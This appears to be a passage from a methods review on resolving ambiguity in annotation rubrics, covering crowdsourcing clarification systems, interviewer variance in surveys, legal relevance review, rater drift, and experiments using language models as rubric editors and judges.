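In TaskMate, which Manam and four colleagues published in 2019 as a successor to WingIt, workers raise questions before the main task starts. The requester writes minimal instructions, and workers find the ambiguities and help to resolve them. The requester no longer has to be available while the main task runs, but Manam and colleagues acknowledge that having workers write detailed instructions costs money and delays the results.

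Making comments compulsory doesn't seem to help. Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, describe an earlier project that required feedback from every worker. A lot of the feedback was unhelpful and hard to filter out automatically, so the researchers made it optional again. WingIt dealt with the same problem by paying nothing for irrelevant guesses.

Reading instructions without any cases may reveal little ambiguity. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022) reports a review of 56 crowdsourcing tasks in which the reviewers judged 12 sets of instructions incomplete and only one ambiguous or vague. Such a review might miss ambiguity because, as Pradhan and colleagues describe it, ambiguity comes from the interaction between the guidelines and a particular case. For example, the question "Is there a dog in this image?" seems clear on its own but becomes ambiguous when the image shows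 a wolf.

### Ambiguous examples in the instructions

Pradhan and colleagues turned that idea into a three-stage procedure:

1. Workers read the instructions and search the web for images that the instructions don't settle. They give each image a short tag, such as "toy dog".
2. The requester picks some of these images and marks each one as a yes or a no.
3. Software adds the marked examples to the instructions, and new workers label the actual data.

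In the first stage, one worker submitted a photograph of a Chihuahua with the tag "toy dog", and the researchers learned that this is a name for small breeds as well as for a plaything. Another sent a picture of a man, which looked like spam until the researchers recognised him as the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter. The researchers' own instructions also turned out to be unclear, and some workers in the pilot sent images that were ambiguous in general but had nothing to do with dogs.

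Seeing earlier workers' examples helped people understand what to look for. Of 15 submissions from workers who could see them, 14 were valid examples of ambiguity, compared with 9 of 15 from workers who couldn't. But the number that the researchers expected to be useful in labelling rose only from 4 to 5.

To test the third stage, the researchers asked three questions about a set of 40 images. Each question had two intended readings, which made six tasks. This is a good way to study accuracy because the same question and image can have different correct answers depending on what the requester wants. Nine workers judged each image under each version of the instructions, and no worker took part in more than one task. The table gives the percentage of labels that matched the intended reading.

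| Question and intended reading | No examples | Random examples | Ambiguous images | Tags only | Images and tags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog: real dogs only | 75.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 | 91.4 |
| Dog: wolves and foxes count too | 70.1 | 66.4 | 89.5 | 91.0 | 87.0 |
| Fake dog: animals easily confused with dogs | 47.8 | 59.0 | 68.5 | 79.0 | 81.8 |
| Fake dog: cartoons, toys, statues and other objects | 78.7 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
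| Toy dog: small breeds | 69.1 | 78.7 | 89.2 | 91.0 | 88.3 |
| Toy dog: children's toys | 92.9 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 96.9 | 96.6 |
| Average of the six | 72.4 | 78.1 | 85.8 | 89.3 | 88.6 |

Tags alone did best in four of the six tasks and beat images alone in all six. A tag names a whole class of cases, so "inanimate objects: no" covers statues, robots and cartoons, while a worker who sees one picture of a statue has to work out what it stands for. Pradhan and colleagues found it surprising that tags with images did worse than tags alone, but the average gap was 0.7 points, which is too small to support much of a conclusion.

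For a rubric owner, this suggests answering the kettle question with a category. "Safety advice that the user didn't request is acceptable" may teach raters more than a sample response containing a bleach warning. Response pairs are longer and messier than pictures, so raters are probably even more likely to draw the wrong lesson from a single sample pair.

Tags helped most when the intended meaning was furthest from the ordinary one. When "toy dog" meant a children's toy, workers were already 93% accurate without tags and had little room to improve. When "fake dog" meant an animal such as a wolf, accuracy rose from 48% to 79% with tags.

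Badly chosen examples can reinforce a misreading. In the task where wolves and foxes counted as dogs, workers without examples labelled these animals correctly 37% of the time, compared with 15% for workers given random examples and 74% for those given tags. These percentages are rough because they seem to come from only three images with nine labels each, but the pattern fits the warning from survey research that people rely too heavily on the examples they are given.

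Pradhan and colleagues also hoped that workers would extend the examples to cases they hadn't seen. In the same task, workers who learned that a robot dog didn't count also stopped counting stuffed toys, which raised accuracy on stuffed toys from 22% without examples to 100% with tags. But on a mixed group of other ambiguous images that the instructions didn't cover, accuracy fell from 89% without examples to 80% with tags and 76% with images. Clarifying one kind of case can apparently make labels on another less accurate. After defining "unnecessary", a rubric owner should check a few pairs that the definition wasn't meant to affect.

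Voting couldn't have fixed these errors, because in two of the tasks, when the instructions contained random examples, the majority of the nine workers was usually wrong about the ambiguous images.

Because nobody could ask questions while labelling, the experiment isolates the effect of better instructions, which WingIt could not. An average gain of 17 points from tags is substantial for a method that doesn't need anyone available to answer questions. But this estimate is likely to be favourable, because the clarifications probably suited the test better than they would suit a new batch of cases. The researchers set the correct answers, chose the clarifying examples, and built the test set partly from ambiguous images that workers had found in the first stage. Pradhan and colleagues don't report what the procedure cost or how long it took, so readers can't compare its cost with that of a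 live question channel.

### Disagreements turned into questions

*Sprout* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2018) presents software of the same name that has workers label a sample of the requester's own data under draft instructions, then picks out the items on which they disagree. A second set of workers decides whether each of these items has more than one correct answer under the instructions. Workers who think it does write a rule that would settle it, while the others give the answer and explain it, which produces a test question for future workers. The software groups the suggestions by topic and shows the groups to the requester as they rewrite the instructions.

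Several details of Sprout would suit a rating project. Writing a rule takes about as much effort as writing a test question, so workers save little effort by pretending an item is clear. Sprout also keeps the category a worker proposes, such as "is a toy bird", but discards the worker's opinion on whether it should count and lets the requester decide. This avoids the problem in WingIt, where workers' wrong guesses reached other workers.

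Sprout can also find some confident misreadings. Sometimes several workers said that an item was perfectly clear and then gave conflicting answers, and Bragg and colleagues treat these items as ambiguous. On the kettle pair, six raters might explain that the bleach warning obviously breaks the rule and four that it obviously doesn't. Sprout would still miss a misreading that all ten shared, because it starts from disagreement between workers.

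To evaluate Sprout, the researchers recruited 11 students to act as requesters. Each wrote instructions for two tasks, one about pictures of cars and one about travel websites, with 18 minutes for each. They used Sprout for one task and, for the other, a tool that let them sort the items into groups without help from workers. Crowd workers had already commented on 300 items per task, with three workers per item, each paid 5 cents per image or 7 cents per website. The comments cost $45 for the cars and $63 for the websites, excluding platform fees and the initial labels.

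Most of the students preferred Sprout, but the evidence that it improved their instructions is weak. Two experts, one of them an author of the paper, scored the instructions from 1 to 5 by how many kinds of ambiguous item they covered, without knowing which tool had produced them. For the car task, the experts' average scores were 4.0 and 3.2 with Sprout and 2.8 and 2.0 without it. The scores for the travel task did not differ. Bragg and colleagues call the car result weakly significant, but its p-value of 0.11 is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

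The students also tended to write longer travel instructions with Sprout (1,672 characters against 1,110) and to cite more examples. Yet these were the instructions that the experts did not rate higher. The extra text may not have covered more of the difficult cases.

The researchers didn't measure whether workers labelled more accurately with the new instructions, because each student had their own idea of what should count as a car and there were no correct answers to match it. The researchers had considered giving every student the same full definition, but students could then have copied it into the instructions, leaving nothing for the tool to find. Expert scores are a poor substitute for accuracy. Manam and colleagues note that in their earlier research, workers' ratings of how clear the instructions were didn't necessarily predict how accurate the results would be. For example, "Find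 the latitude and longitude of Washington" is easy to read but doesn't specify which Washington is meant.

One student wanted to sort items by herself first, so that the workers' comments wouldn't influence her idea of the task. Rubric owners face the same choice. If they decide what "unnecessary" means before reading raters' questions, they may overlook cases like the bleach warning. If they read the questions first, the most common misreading may start to look like the natural one. In a trial of clarification, the intended reading has to be on record before anyone asks a question, or the researchers can't tell whether the labels moved towards that reading or the reading shifted to fit the labels.

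### Argument between raters

Crowdsourcing researchers have often assumed that workers work independently, as *Working in Pairs* (2018) observes, and have concentrated on how to combine their answers. Some have instead let workers compare reasons. In Revolt, a system for labelling images that Chang, Amershi and Kamar built in 2017, workers first label an image alone. If their labels conflict, they explain their choices, read one another's explanations and label again. According to Pradhan and colleagues, collecting explanations without having workers read them and label again did not raise accuracy.

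Other systems use live conversation. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), Schaekermann and colleagues studied group chat between crowd workers. In Cicero (Chen and colleagues, 2019), workers are trained to argue and then do so in real time. Pradhan and colleagues report that chat let workers justify themselves better than written excerpts did, but made the task longer. They also report that Cicero produced accurate labels, but that its cost limits where it can be used.

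Money may be the harder constraint. Pradhan and colleagues also describe Microtalk, a 2016 method that showed workers an argument for the opposite answer and asked them to reconsider. It generally raised accuracy, but on a fixed budget, its designers got better results by paying for more labels instead.

Raters can find out what the rubric owner meant by asking the owner, but not by arguing with each other, because then they can reason only from the text and the case in front of them. In the dog experiment, one requester wanted wolves and foxes to count. Workers couldn't have inferred that rule from the question "Is there a dog in this image?", however carefully they reasoned, and the better debater would probably have argued for the wrong label.

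Suppose three of the ten kettle raters, drawn at random, discuss the pair, and the majority always persuades the minority. Six of the ten have misread "unnecessary", so at least two of the three have misread it in 80 of the 120 possible trios. The group therefore has a 33% chance of settling on the intended reading, compared with 40% for a single rater, even though its members now agree perfectly. In real discussions the majority doesn't always prevail. If the four who read the item correctly have better reasons and can explain them, discussion will help.

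In WingIt's experiment, reading each other's suggestions hardly helped workers until a requester confirmed or corrected those suggestions. The workers passed on guesses without debating them, so the experiment didn't test whether debate would help. It does suggest that workers couldn't work out the intended meaning by themselves.

Argument works better for questions of fact. A rater who doesn't know that vinegar and bleach give off chlorine can learn it from another rater and look it up. The group can also catch slips, such as overlooking the warning, and neither correction depends on the rubric owner.

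Raters who argue also try to change each other's labels, which clarification is supposed to avoid. This does the most harm in a descriptive task. A difference of values is irresolvable in the sense used in the title of Schaekermann and colleagues' paper, and a label that raters agree on only because they are tired of arguing records neither view.

Revolt has one advantage for a rubric owner who hasn't settled on a reading. Bragg and colleagues explain that its output groups the ambiguous items by type, which makes relabelling cheaper. A preference project could group all the pairs in which one response gives unrequested safety advice, and the owner could rule on them together later. But Revolt asks workers to explain and categorise every item they disagree on, which Bragg and colleagues consider too expensive for large datasets. They also note that its evaluation used simulated requesters.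 Because Revolt leaves the instructions unchanged, the next batch of raters will disagree over the same ambiguities.

### Questions to a legal expert

Document review for lawsuits has a closer equivalent of the rubric owner. In the interactive task of the Legal Track at TREC, a long-running series of search technology evaluations, teams searched a large collection for documents relevant to a legal request. They could put questions to a lawyer, the "topic authority", whose view of relevance was the standard for scoring their results, so they had an intended reading to check against. Judging relevance to a broadly worded request is also closer to applying a rubric item than looking up a release date is.

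But the task compared complete search efforts that used different software and different people, and every team had access to the authority. A team that asked more questions and scored higher may also have had better software or more experienced reviewers. To test the effect of clarification, a trial would have to give two groups of reviewers the same team's method and let only one group call the authority.

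## Consistency between raters when questions are answered

On the Legal Track, all teams put their questions about a given topic to the same lawyer. A large rating project may need ten people to answer questions, and they won't all give the same answer. One might tell the kettle rater that "unnecessary" means "irrelevant to safety", and another that it means "of no use to this user". Raters who hear the second definition may well mark the bleach warning as a fault.

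Clarification has two opposite effects on consistency. It makes raters' labels more alike by giving them a shared interpretation, but differences between answerers also affect the labels. Conrad and Schober acknowledge that in interviewing, explanations may standardise what a question means, but nobody can guarantee that interviewers will all behave alike. *Collaborative Research*, the proposal for the German interviewing experiment, says that survey researchers, particularly government agencies, have hesitated to use conversational interviewing partly because they fear this variation. It also notes that interviewers vary even under standardised rules, perhaps because respondents ask for explanations and some interviewers give them anyway.

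### Bias and variance

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new model, A, beats an old one, B. Write t for the share of labels that would favour A if every rater applied the intended reading, and x for the share that the project actually records. The mean squared error is the average of (x − t)² over many imagined repetitions of the project, and it has two parts:

mean squared error = (average x − t)² + variance of x

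The first part is the squared bias. A misreading that most raters share causes bias, and buying more labels doesn't reduce that bias. The variance measures how much x would change between repetitions with different raters and answerers.

If n labels are independent, the variance of x is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the expected share for A. Labels that depend on the same answerer are not independent. Let σ² be the variance of a single label, m the number of labels that each answerer serves, and ρ the correlation between two labels with the same answerer. The sum of m such labels has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², because each of the m labels covaries with the m − 1 others. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

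(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The term in square brackets is the ratio of the variance to what it would be if the labels were independent. The same ratio applies to the whole project if the answerers work separately and each serves the same number of labels.

In an invented example, t is 0.70 and the developer buys 1,000 labels. Under strict standardisation, misreadings lower the expected share to 0.55, a bias of −0.15. Clarification raises it to 0.67, a bias of −0.03. However, ten answerers each handle questions for 100 labels, and with ρ at 0.05 this multiplies the variance by 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. The last row of the table shows a strict protocol whose rubric is clear enough that its bias is also −0.03.

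| Invented protocol | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error | Square root, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict, bias −0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.0002 | 0.0227 | 15.1 |
| Clarification, bias −0.03 | 0.0009 | 0.0013 | 0.0022 | 4.7 |
| Strict, bias −0.03 | 0.0009 | 0.0002 | 0.0011 | 3.3 |

Clarification outperforms the first strict protocol by a factor of ten, even though the answerers' influence makes 1,000 labels equivalent to only about 168 independent ones. It does worse than the strict protocol with the clear rubric. The two approaches perform equally well when the strict protocol's bias is about 4.5 percentage points, so a project with a well-tested rubric could get worse results by having ten people explain it.

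Even a correlation of 0.05 means that the expected share for A has a standard deviation of about 10.5 points between answerers. Increasing the number of labels from 1,000 to 10,000 with the same ten answerers would reduce the mean squared error only from 0.0022 to 0.0020. Spreading the original 1,000 labels over 50 answerers would reduce it to 0.0013, because their individual tendencies would partly cancel out.

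The same formula gives an error of 0.0122 for a single answerer chosen at random from the same pool. That answerer's quirks would shift every label in the same direction, so nobody could detect them by comparing raters. The formula doesn't apply to the rubric owner, whose reading is the intended one by definition, although a busy owner can still explain it badly.

The example favours strict standardisation because it treats that protocol's labels as independent, although a rater who misreads an item will probably repeat the mistake across her pairs. If ten raters gave 100 labels each and their private readings also produced a correlation of 0.05, the variance in the last row would be 5.95 times larger too. The strict protocol's error would then be 0.0022, the same as with clarification, assuming that the explanations had removed the raters' private differences.

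The example also assumes that every label reflects an answer, but many raters never ask. Suppose one in five labels, chosen at random, follows an answer. Two labels assigned to the same answerer then both follow an answer only 1/25 of the time, so the average correlation falls to 0.002 and the variance is only 1.2 times larger. But the bias also shrinks by only a fifth as much, which leaves a bias of −0.126 and an error of 0.0162.

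### How much interviewers differ

Nobody seems to have measured ρ for people who answer raters' questions, but researchers have measured it for interviewers, and it can be far higher than 0.05. *The influence of interviewers on survey responses among female sex workers* analyses data from three Zambian border towns, where 16 interviewers each conducted at least 60 interviews. On average, a sixth of the variance in answers was between interviewers, rising to almost a third for questions about psychological ill-health and violence.

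Values of ρ that high would increase the error in the invented project without reversing its result. Under clarification, the error rises to 0.0048 when ρ is 1/6 and to 0.0084 when ρ is 1/3, still well below the 0.0227 of the badly biased strict protocol. Answerers are also unlikely to differ so much. Someone may tell one interviewer about violence and hide it from another, but there is no obvious parallel to this in a written exchange about a rubric item.

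Ambiguous items resemble another kind of question that is prone to interviewer effects. In *Separating Interviewer and Sampling-Point Effects*, Schnell and Kreuter write that interviewers can elicit different interpretations of questions about subjects that respondents don't know well or have no settled idea of. A rater who is unsure what "unnecessary" means may similarly adopt the first interpretation she hears.

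### The German experiment

West and colleagues tested directly whether conversational interviewing increases variation between interviewers. West (2019) describes the design in *Designing Studies for Comparing Interviewer Variance Components in Two Groups*, a set of workshop slides. The researchers chose 15 large areas of Germany and randomly sampled 480 employed adults in each, all of whom had been unemployed at least once. Four interviewers worked in each area, two rigorously trained in conversational interviewing and two in standardised interviewing, and each received 120 names at random.

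Random assignment within areas matters because interviewers usually work close to home. If one had visited only city flats and another only farmhouses, their results would have differed even if they had interviewed identically. The 30-minute interviews took place between April and October 2014 and covered housing, employment histories and social networks. The researchers chose questions that were hard to answer, and wrote many of them so that they could check the answers against the official employment records.

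Variation between interviewers rose significantly on 5 of 55 items, according to West's slides. He singles out the number of rooms in the home, weekly working hours, the longest period of employment in the past 20 years, the number of close friends outside the household, and the length of the interview. Testing 55 items at the usual 5% threshold would produce two or three significant differences by chance, in either direction, so five may overstate the problem. Where variation rose, accuracy improved enough that the mean squared error still fell. West and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their 2018 paper.

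This is the best evidence that several people can explain questions without making the data much less consistent, but it can't rule out a modest increase in variation between interviewers. With only 30 interviewers per technique, any estimate of that variation has a standard error of at least a quarter of its value. West used simulations to choose a sample large enough to detect realistic differences, which was about 1,800 interviews, or 30 per interviewer.

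That workload also limits how far the result applies to labelling. At a ρ of 0.05, an interviewer with 30 respondents multiplies the variance by 2.45, but an answerer who serves 1,000 labels multiplies it by 51, so variation that hardly matters in a survey could matter a great deal in a rating project. The interviewers also had official definitions to explain, as Hubbard and colleagues point out about the whole series of studies. If the rubric owner has never defined "unnecessary" in writing, each answerer has to make up a definition, and answerers will probably differ more than the interviewers did.

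### Different people or different answers

Interviewers can get different results because they explain questions differently or because different people agree to talk to them. West, Conrad and colleagues (2018), in *Nonresponse and measurement error variance among interviewers in standardized and conversational interviewing*, used official records to separate the two. They could compare each interviewer's respondents with everyone on her list, and the respondents' answers with the records.

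Differences in the answers were generally the larger source of variation under both techniques, but respondents' age was an exception. Average age varied a good deal among the conversational interviewers, and the records show that they had recruited people of different ages. Without the records, a researcher could have blamed the interviewing technique and concluded, in West's example, that these interviewers are bad at measuring age.

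The question about the longest period of employment showed the opposite pattern. Respondents' errors varied substantially from one conversational interviewer to another, and West suggests that the interviewers may have used the technique unevenly and needed retraining. This question is closer to an ambiguous rubric item than the age question is, because it requires a judgement about what counts as continuous employment.

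A rating project can mistake differences between raters for effects of the answers they receive. Suppose the night-shift manager answers questions from raters in another country, and their labels differ from the day shift's. The manager's answers may be responsible, or the raters may have different values. Assigning raters to answerers at random, and giving each group a random share of the response pairs, would separate these explanations.

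### Written answers for everyone

Giving everyone the same written answers avoids differences between answerers. Webber (2012) tested something close to this in *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?*, using material from the Legal Track. The topic authority spent dozens of hours with the search teams, then wrote five pages of guidelines for the people who judged documents. They listed the kinds of document that counted as relevant and gave examples.

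Two final-year school students on internships, who appear to be Webber's co-authors on the published paper, judged documents about the destruction or retention of evidence. They judged one set with only the one-sentence description of the topic and another with the full guidelines. Each set contained about 234 documents, half of them relevant, and most came from cases where a search team had appealed against an earlier judgement. The official labels were those that stood after the topic authority ruled on the appeals, so they serve as the intended reading. At the end, the students went back over batches from both sets together.

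| Cohen's kappa | Short description, alone | Guidelines, alone | Short description, joint review | Guidelines, joint review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between the two students | 0.519 | 0.528 | 0.992 | 0.950 |
| First student and official labels | 0.454 | 0.555 | 0.677 | 0.665 |
| Second student and official labels | 0.710 | 0.637 | 0.686 | 0.674 |

The guidelines made almost no difference to how often the students agreed with each other. One student's labels moved closer to the official ones, and the other's moved further away. The published paper, *Effect of written instructions on assessor agreement* (Webber, Toth and Desamito, 2012), reports no significant increase in agreement between the students or with the official labels.

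Webber had expected the guidelines to help. He suggests that the topic authority may have been unable to put their idea of relevance into writing, or that people can't keep so many instructions in mind. He also warns that the result may not hold for other topics, instructions or assessors. The experiment was large enough to detect a rise in kappa of about 0.23, so it could easily have missed a smaller improvement. The result doesn't contradict the large gain in agreement that Röttger and colleagues found with detailed guidelines. Their raters agreed much less to begin with, and the guidelines may have settled the points they disagreed on.

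Joint review raised the kappa between the students from about 0.52 to more than 0.95, but their average kappa with the official labels rose only from about 0.59 to 0.68. Only the first student improved significantly, and Webber thinks that student may simply have been drawn towards the other's view.

The result was even worse in a small pilot on another topic. The students' kappa with each other was higher after they discussed what counted as relevant (0.325) than when they worked from the short description (0.229), but the first student's kappa with the official labels was lower (0.220 compared with 0.557). That drop just missed statistical significance, with about 80 documents per condition.

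Raters in these experiments could not ask the topic authority questions while judging. The five pages written in advance may have covered many points on which the students already agreed and missed others on which they differed. Answering a rater's own question at least addresses something she found unclear, but whether answering questions would have worked better is untested.

### Drift

Answers can also change gradually during a project, which is called drift. The rubric owner may become stricter about "unnecessary" after seeing a week of responses padded with warnings. Answerers may shorten "irrelevant to safety" to "not needed" because they have typed it so many times. A version number won't reveal drift if the text of the rubric stays the same.

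Survey interviewers also change with practice. In *Positive Learning or Deviant Interviewing?*, Kosyakova, Olbrich and colleagues study how experience in the profession and experience gained during a particular survey each affect the length of interviews. As their title suggests, a change in speed can have more than one explanation. An answerer who replies faster in the tenth week may understand the rubric better, or may have stopped reading the questions properly.

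Drift can make equally good models look different, as can a definition introduced between two comparisons. Suppose raters compare model A with B in the first week, when the bias is −0.03, and compare model C, which is as good as A, with B in the last week, when the bias is −0.09. C will appear six percentage points worse than A. Mixing both comparisons into every week's work removes this difference, but leaves the average bias of −0.06 in both results.

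To detect drift, a project can put old response pairs into later batches. Graders for the US National Assessment of Educational Progress did something similar in 2002, when they rescored pupils' essays from earlier years. NCES's *Range of response codes, percentage exact agreement, and intraclass correlation* lists thousands of rescored essays per question. Exact agreement was 66% to 75% on five of the eighth-grade questions, which used a six-point scale.

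Exact agreement between old and new scores isn't enough to identify drift, though. If graders mark a third of the essays one point lower than before, exact agreement is 67%. It is also 67% if they mark a sixth one point lower and a sixth one point higher, but the average score doesn't change. A rating project should also check whether the changed labels mostly favour one kind of response.

The project can test its answerers in the same way by sending them an old question again, reworded so that they don't recognise it. If the reply in week eight contradicts the one in week two, the labels made between those replies need checking. The rubric owner should also relabel some pairs without seeing the earlier labels. Otherwise, a change in how the owner interprets the rubric will look like a decline in the raters' accuracy.

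### What a project should measure

Agreement statistics detect answerer effects nearly as poorly as they detect shared misreadings. If 67% of raters choose A on a single pair and ρ is 0.05 as before, two raters with different answerers give the same label 0.67² + 0.33² = 55.8% of the time, and two raters with the same answerer do so 58.0% of the time. Few managers would worry about a two-point gap, but with 100 labels per answerer, the correlation behind it makes the variance almost six times larger.

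A project can find the effect more easily if it records who answered each question and which labels followed. With 100 independent labels per answerer, the share of labels for A would vary between answerers by chance, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. At a ρ of 0.05, the standard deviation would be 11.5 points, which is hard to miss. At a ρ of 0.01, it would be 6.6 points, which could easily be chance with only ten answerers.

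West recommends monitoring interviewers while a survey is running. His method estimates how much each interviewer differs from the average and shrinks the estimate towards zero when there is little data. In the simplest case, the raw difference is multiplied by mρ/(1 + (m − 1)ρ). If the raters helped by one answerer choose A 12 percentage points more often than average, the estimated effect is about 10 points after 100 labels but only 4 after 10 labels. This keeps a manager from retraining an answerer over a few unusual labels.

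If the rubric owner labels 200 random pairs without seeing the raters' labels, and finds that the raters are 85% accurate, the margin of error is about five points either way. The project should also report which way the errors go. At 85% accuracy, A's share is 15 percentage points too low if all the wrong labels favour B, but unbiased if they split evenly between A and B.

The most direct way to check whether an answer helped is to have raters relabel some earlier pairs after hearing it. Some labels will change anyway, as some survey answers did between two strict interviews, so a comparison group that hasn't heard the answer should relabel the same pairs. If the answer helped, the first group's labels will move further towards the owner's than the comparison group's do. Raters who ask questions may differ from those who don't, so the project should choose at random who hears the answer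 first and tell everyone else once the check is finished.

How much precision a project needs depends on its purpose. If it only needs to rank several models, some disagreement about the rubric may not matter. Webber cites research by Ellen Voorhees in which search systems came out in almost the same order whichever assessors' judgements she used. The rank correlation was 0.94, so about 97% of pairs of systems kept their order. Webber finds this unsurprising if the assessors' differences are unrelated to the differences between systems. The kettle misreading doesn't meet that condition, because it lowers the scores only of models that give unrequested safety advice.

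## Clarification by language models

A language model could answer raters' questions at any hour, and every rater would have the same answerer. That would remove the differences between ten human answerers, although any mistake the model made consistently would reach every rater. Developers can also have a model rewrite unclear items, or suggest labels for raters to check. In the kettle project, the model's output might look like this:

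| Use | Example of the model's output | Is it clarification? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering a rater's question | "Unnecessary" means "irrelevant to safety". | Yes |
| Rewriting the item | No warnings that are irrelevant to safety. | Yes |
| Suggesting a label | Response A is better. | No, it steers the rater |

Researchers have tested rewritten rubric items mostly on other language models, and they have tested suggested labels on people. There is much less evidence about models that answer raters' questions.

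### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

Developers often use language models as judges, which score outputs against a rubric in place of human raters. If several judges disagree, the rubric may be unclear, so a developer might hope to find and repair the unclear parts without paying for human labels. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with three Claude models from Anthropic and one small model each from OpenAI and Google. Their procedure had five steps:

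1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split the rubric for each quality, such as the coherence of a summary, into separate clauses.
2. Each judge marked every clause as passed, failed or not applicable for a sample of outputs, and gave a short reason.
3. The researchers computed how often the ten possible pairs of judges gave different verdicts on each clause. They selected the most disputed clauses, up to five and never more than half of those for any one quality.
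4. The editor rewrote each selected clause once. It received the outputs that had split the judges and the judges' reasons, but no human labels. If the judges had unanimously passed some outputs and unanimously failed others, up to two contrasting pairs went into the rubric as examples.
5. All five judges scored new outputs with the edited rubric.

Almost any edit might help, so Han and Kim also tested whether it mattered which clauses the editor changed. The same editor rewrote 23 selected clauses in one version and, as a control, 23 clauses drawn at random from those the procedure had not selected in another.

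They used three datasets with existing human ratings. SummEval contains summaries of news articles, HealthBench contains medical conversations graded by physicians, and USR Topical-Chat contains conversational replies. The table shows how much the targeted edits changed agreement, with 95% intervals in brackets. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between judges. The measure of agreement with people differs between datasets, so the figures in the last column aren't comparable.

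| Dataset | Between judges, compared with the original rubric | Between judges, compared with the random edits | With people, compared with the original rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

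Han and Kim decided in advance to count a change in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its interval excluded zero. On SummEval, the change met this standard against both the original rubric and the random edits, so choosing disputed clauses made the judges more consistent there. On HealthBench and USR, the change met it in neither comparison. The fall in agreement with physicians on HealthBench was not significant after Han and Kim corrected for making nine comparisons.

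On SummEval, Han and Kim detected no improvement in the judges' agreement with the experts. Kendall's τ was about 0.50 with either rubric, so, ignoring ties, the judges' combined scores put about 75% of pairs of summaries in the same order as the experts did. The interval for the difference between rubrics runs from about two fewer pairs in a hundred ordered as the experts ordered them to about one more. Han and Kim did not run an equivalence test and warn against reading the result as evidence of no change, but a large improvement is unlikely.

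Agreement with people was slightly higher after the random edits than after the targeted ones on all three datasets, by 0.022 on SummEval, 0.007 on HealthBench and 0.012 on USR. All three intervals include zero, so the differences could be due to chance.

The HealthBench result is weak evidence about whether the method can work on medical rubrics. The editor changed only 5 of the 34 criteria, and those five applied to 15% of the test cases. None of the five had suitable examples to attach, so the edits changed only the wording.

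### Agreement on the wrong reading

The SummEval result probably arose because the editor had no information about which reading the experts had applied. Its material showed that the judges disagreed, and why, but not which of them the experts would have sided with.

Suppose five judges assess the kettle pair. Three take "unnecessary" to mean "not asked for" and choose B, and two take it to mean "irrelevant to safety" and choose A. Accuracy is 40%, and 4 of the 10 pairs of judges agree. If the editor rewrites the item as "no warnings that the user did not ask for", all five choose B, so agreement rises to 100% but accuracy falls to zero. If the editor instead writes "no warnings that are irrelevant to safety", all five choose A, and agreement and accuracy both reach 100%.

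More generally, let s be the share of judges who already hold the intended reading, and q the probability that the editor chooses it. If every judge follows the new wording, agreement becomes perfect whichever reading the editor chooses, while accuracy changes by q − s on average. For example, if half the judges already hold the intended reading and the editor chooses it half the time, agreement becomes perfect but average accuracy stays the same.

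Other features of the experiment may have contributed. The experts had rated the summaries under the original guidelines, so if they had read a clause in different ways themselves, no rewrite could match all their ratings. Han and Kim also point out that the editor belongs to the same family as three of the judges, which may have favoured wording that those judges interpret alike. Not every judge became more consistent after the edits. When the two larger Claude models scored the same summaries repeatedly, Opus's scores differed in 11.3% of comparisons, up from 8.6% before the edits, and Sonnet's in 9.2%, up from 6.2%.

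No human raters saw the rewritten clauses, so it is unknown whether people would have found them clearer. The warning still applies to projects with human raters, because an editor that doesn't know the intended reading must guess it regardless of who applies the rubric. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the original annotation instructions to choose between the readings. In a project with a rubric owner, it is easier for the model to list the competing readings and the owner to pick one, much as the requester does in Sprout.

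Some disputed clauses are unambiguous. One HealthBench criterion passes a response only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response asked follow-up questions and should therefore fail, then marked the criterion as met. The criterion states exactly when to mark it as met, so this looks more like a slip, although Han and Kim treat it as a kind of ambiguity. A rubric owner might prevent it by avoiding the negative wording.

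### Edits that help model judges

Other rubric edits have also increased agreement between model judges and people. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on school essays and on how well AI outputs followed instructions. For the essays, they added context and three scored examples to the criteria. When each criterion was sent in a separate request, these additions significantly raised GPT-4o's agreement with human scorers on all 13 criteria. For word choice on one essay question, agreement (τ) rose from 0.452 to 0.554. Llama's agreement rose significantly on two criteria, fell significantly on three and did not change significantly on the other eight.

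The source of the examples may explain why these edits improved agreement with people and the targeted edits on SummEval did not. Huynh and colleagues chose essays that people had scored high, medium and low, so a judge could infer how people had applied the criteria. Han and Kim used outputs on which the five judges already agreed, so their examples reflected only the judges' interpretation. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies also used different models and tasks, but it gives rubric owners a reason to label the examples themselves before a model writes anything around them.

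A judge's agreement with people also depends on how it receives the criteria. In the instruction-following task, GPT-4o's agreement was 0.167 when it answered all the yes-or-no questions about an output in one request and 0.464 when it answered them separately. In the single request, it leaned heavily towards "yes". Asking for one overall score, instead of splitting the judgement into small questions, gave higher agreement than either, at 0.536. Huynh and colleagues suspect that the questions did worse because counting the "yes" answers gave each one the same weight, whereas people care about some requirements more than others.

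In this study too, only the models saw the edited rubrics. The human scores came from existing datasets, so the results can't show that examples or separate questions would make human labels more accurate.

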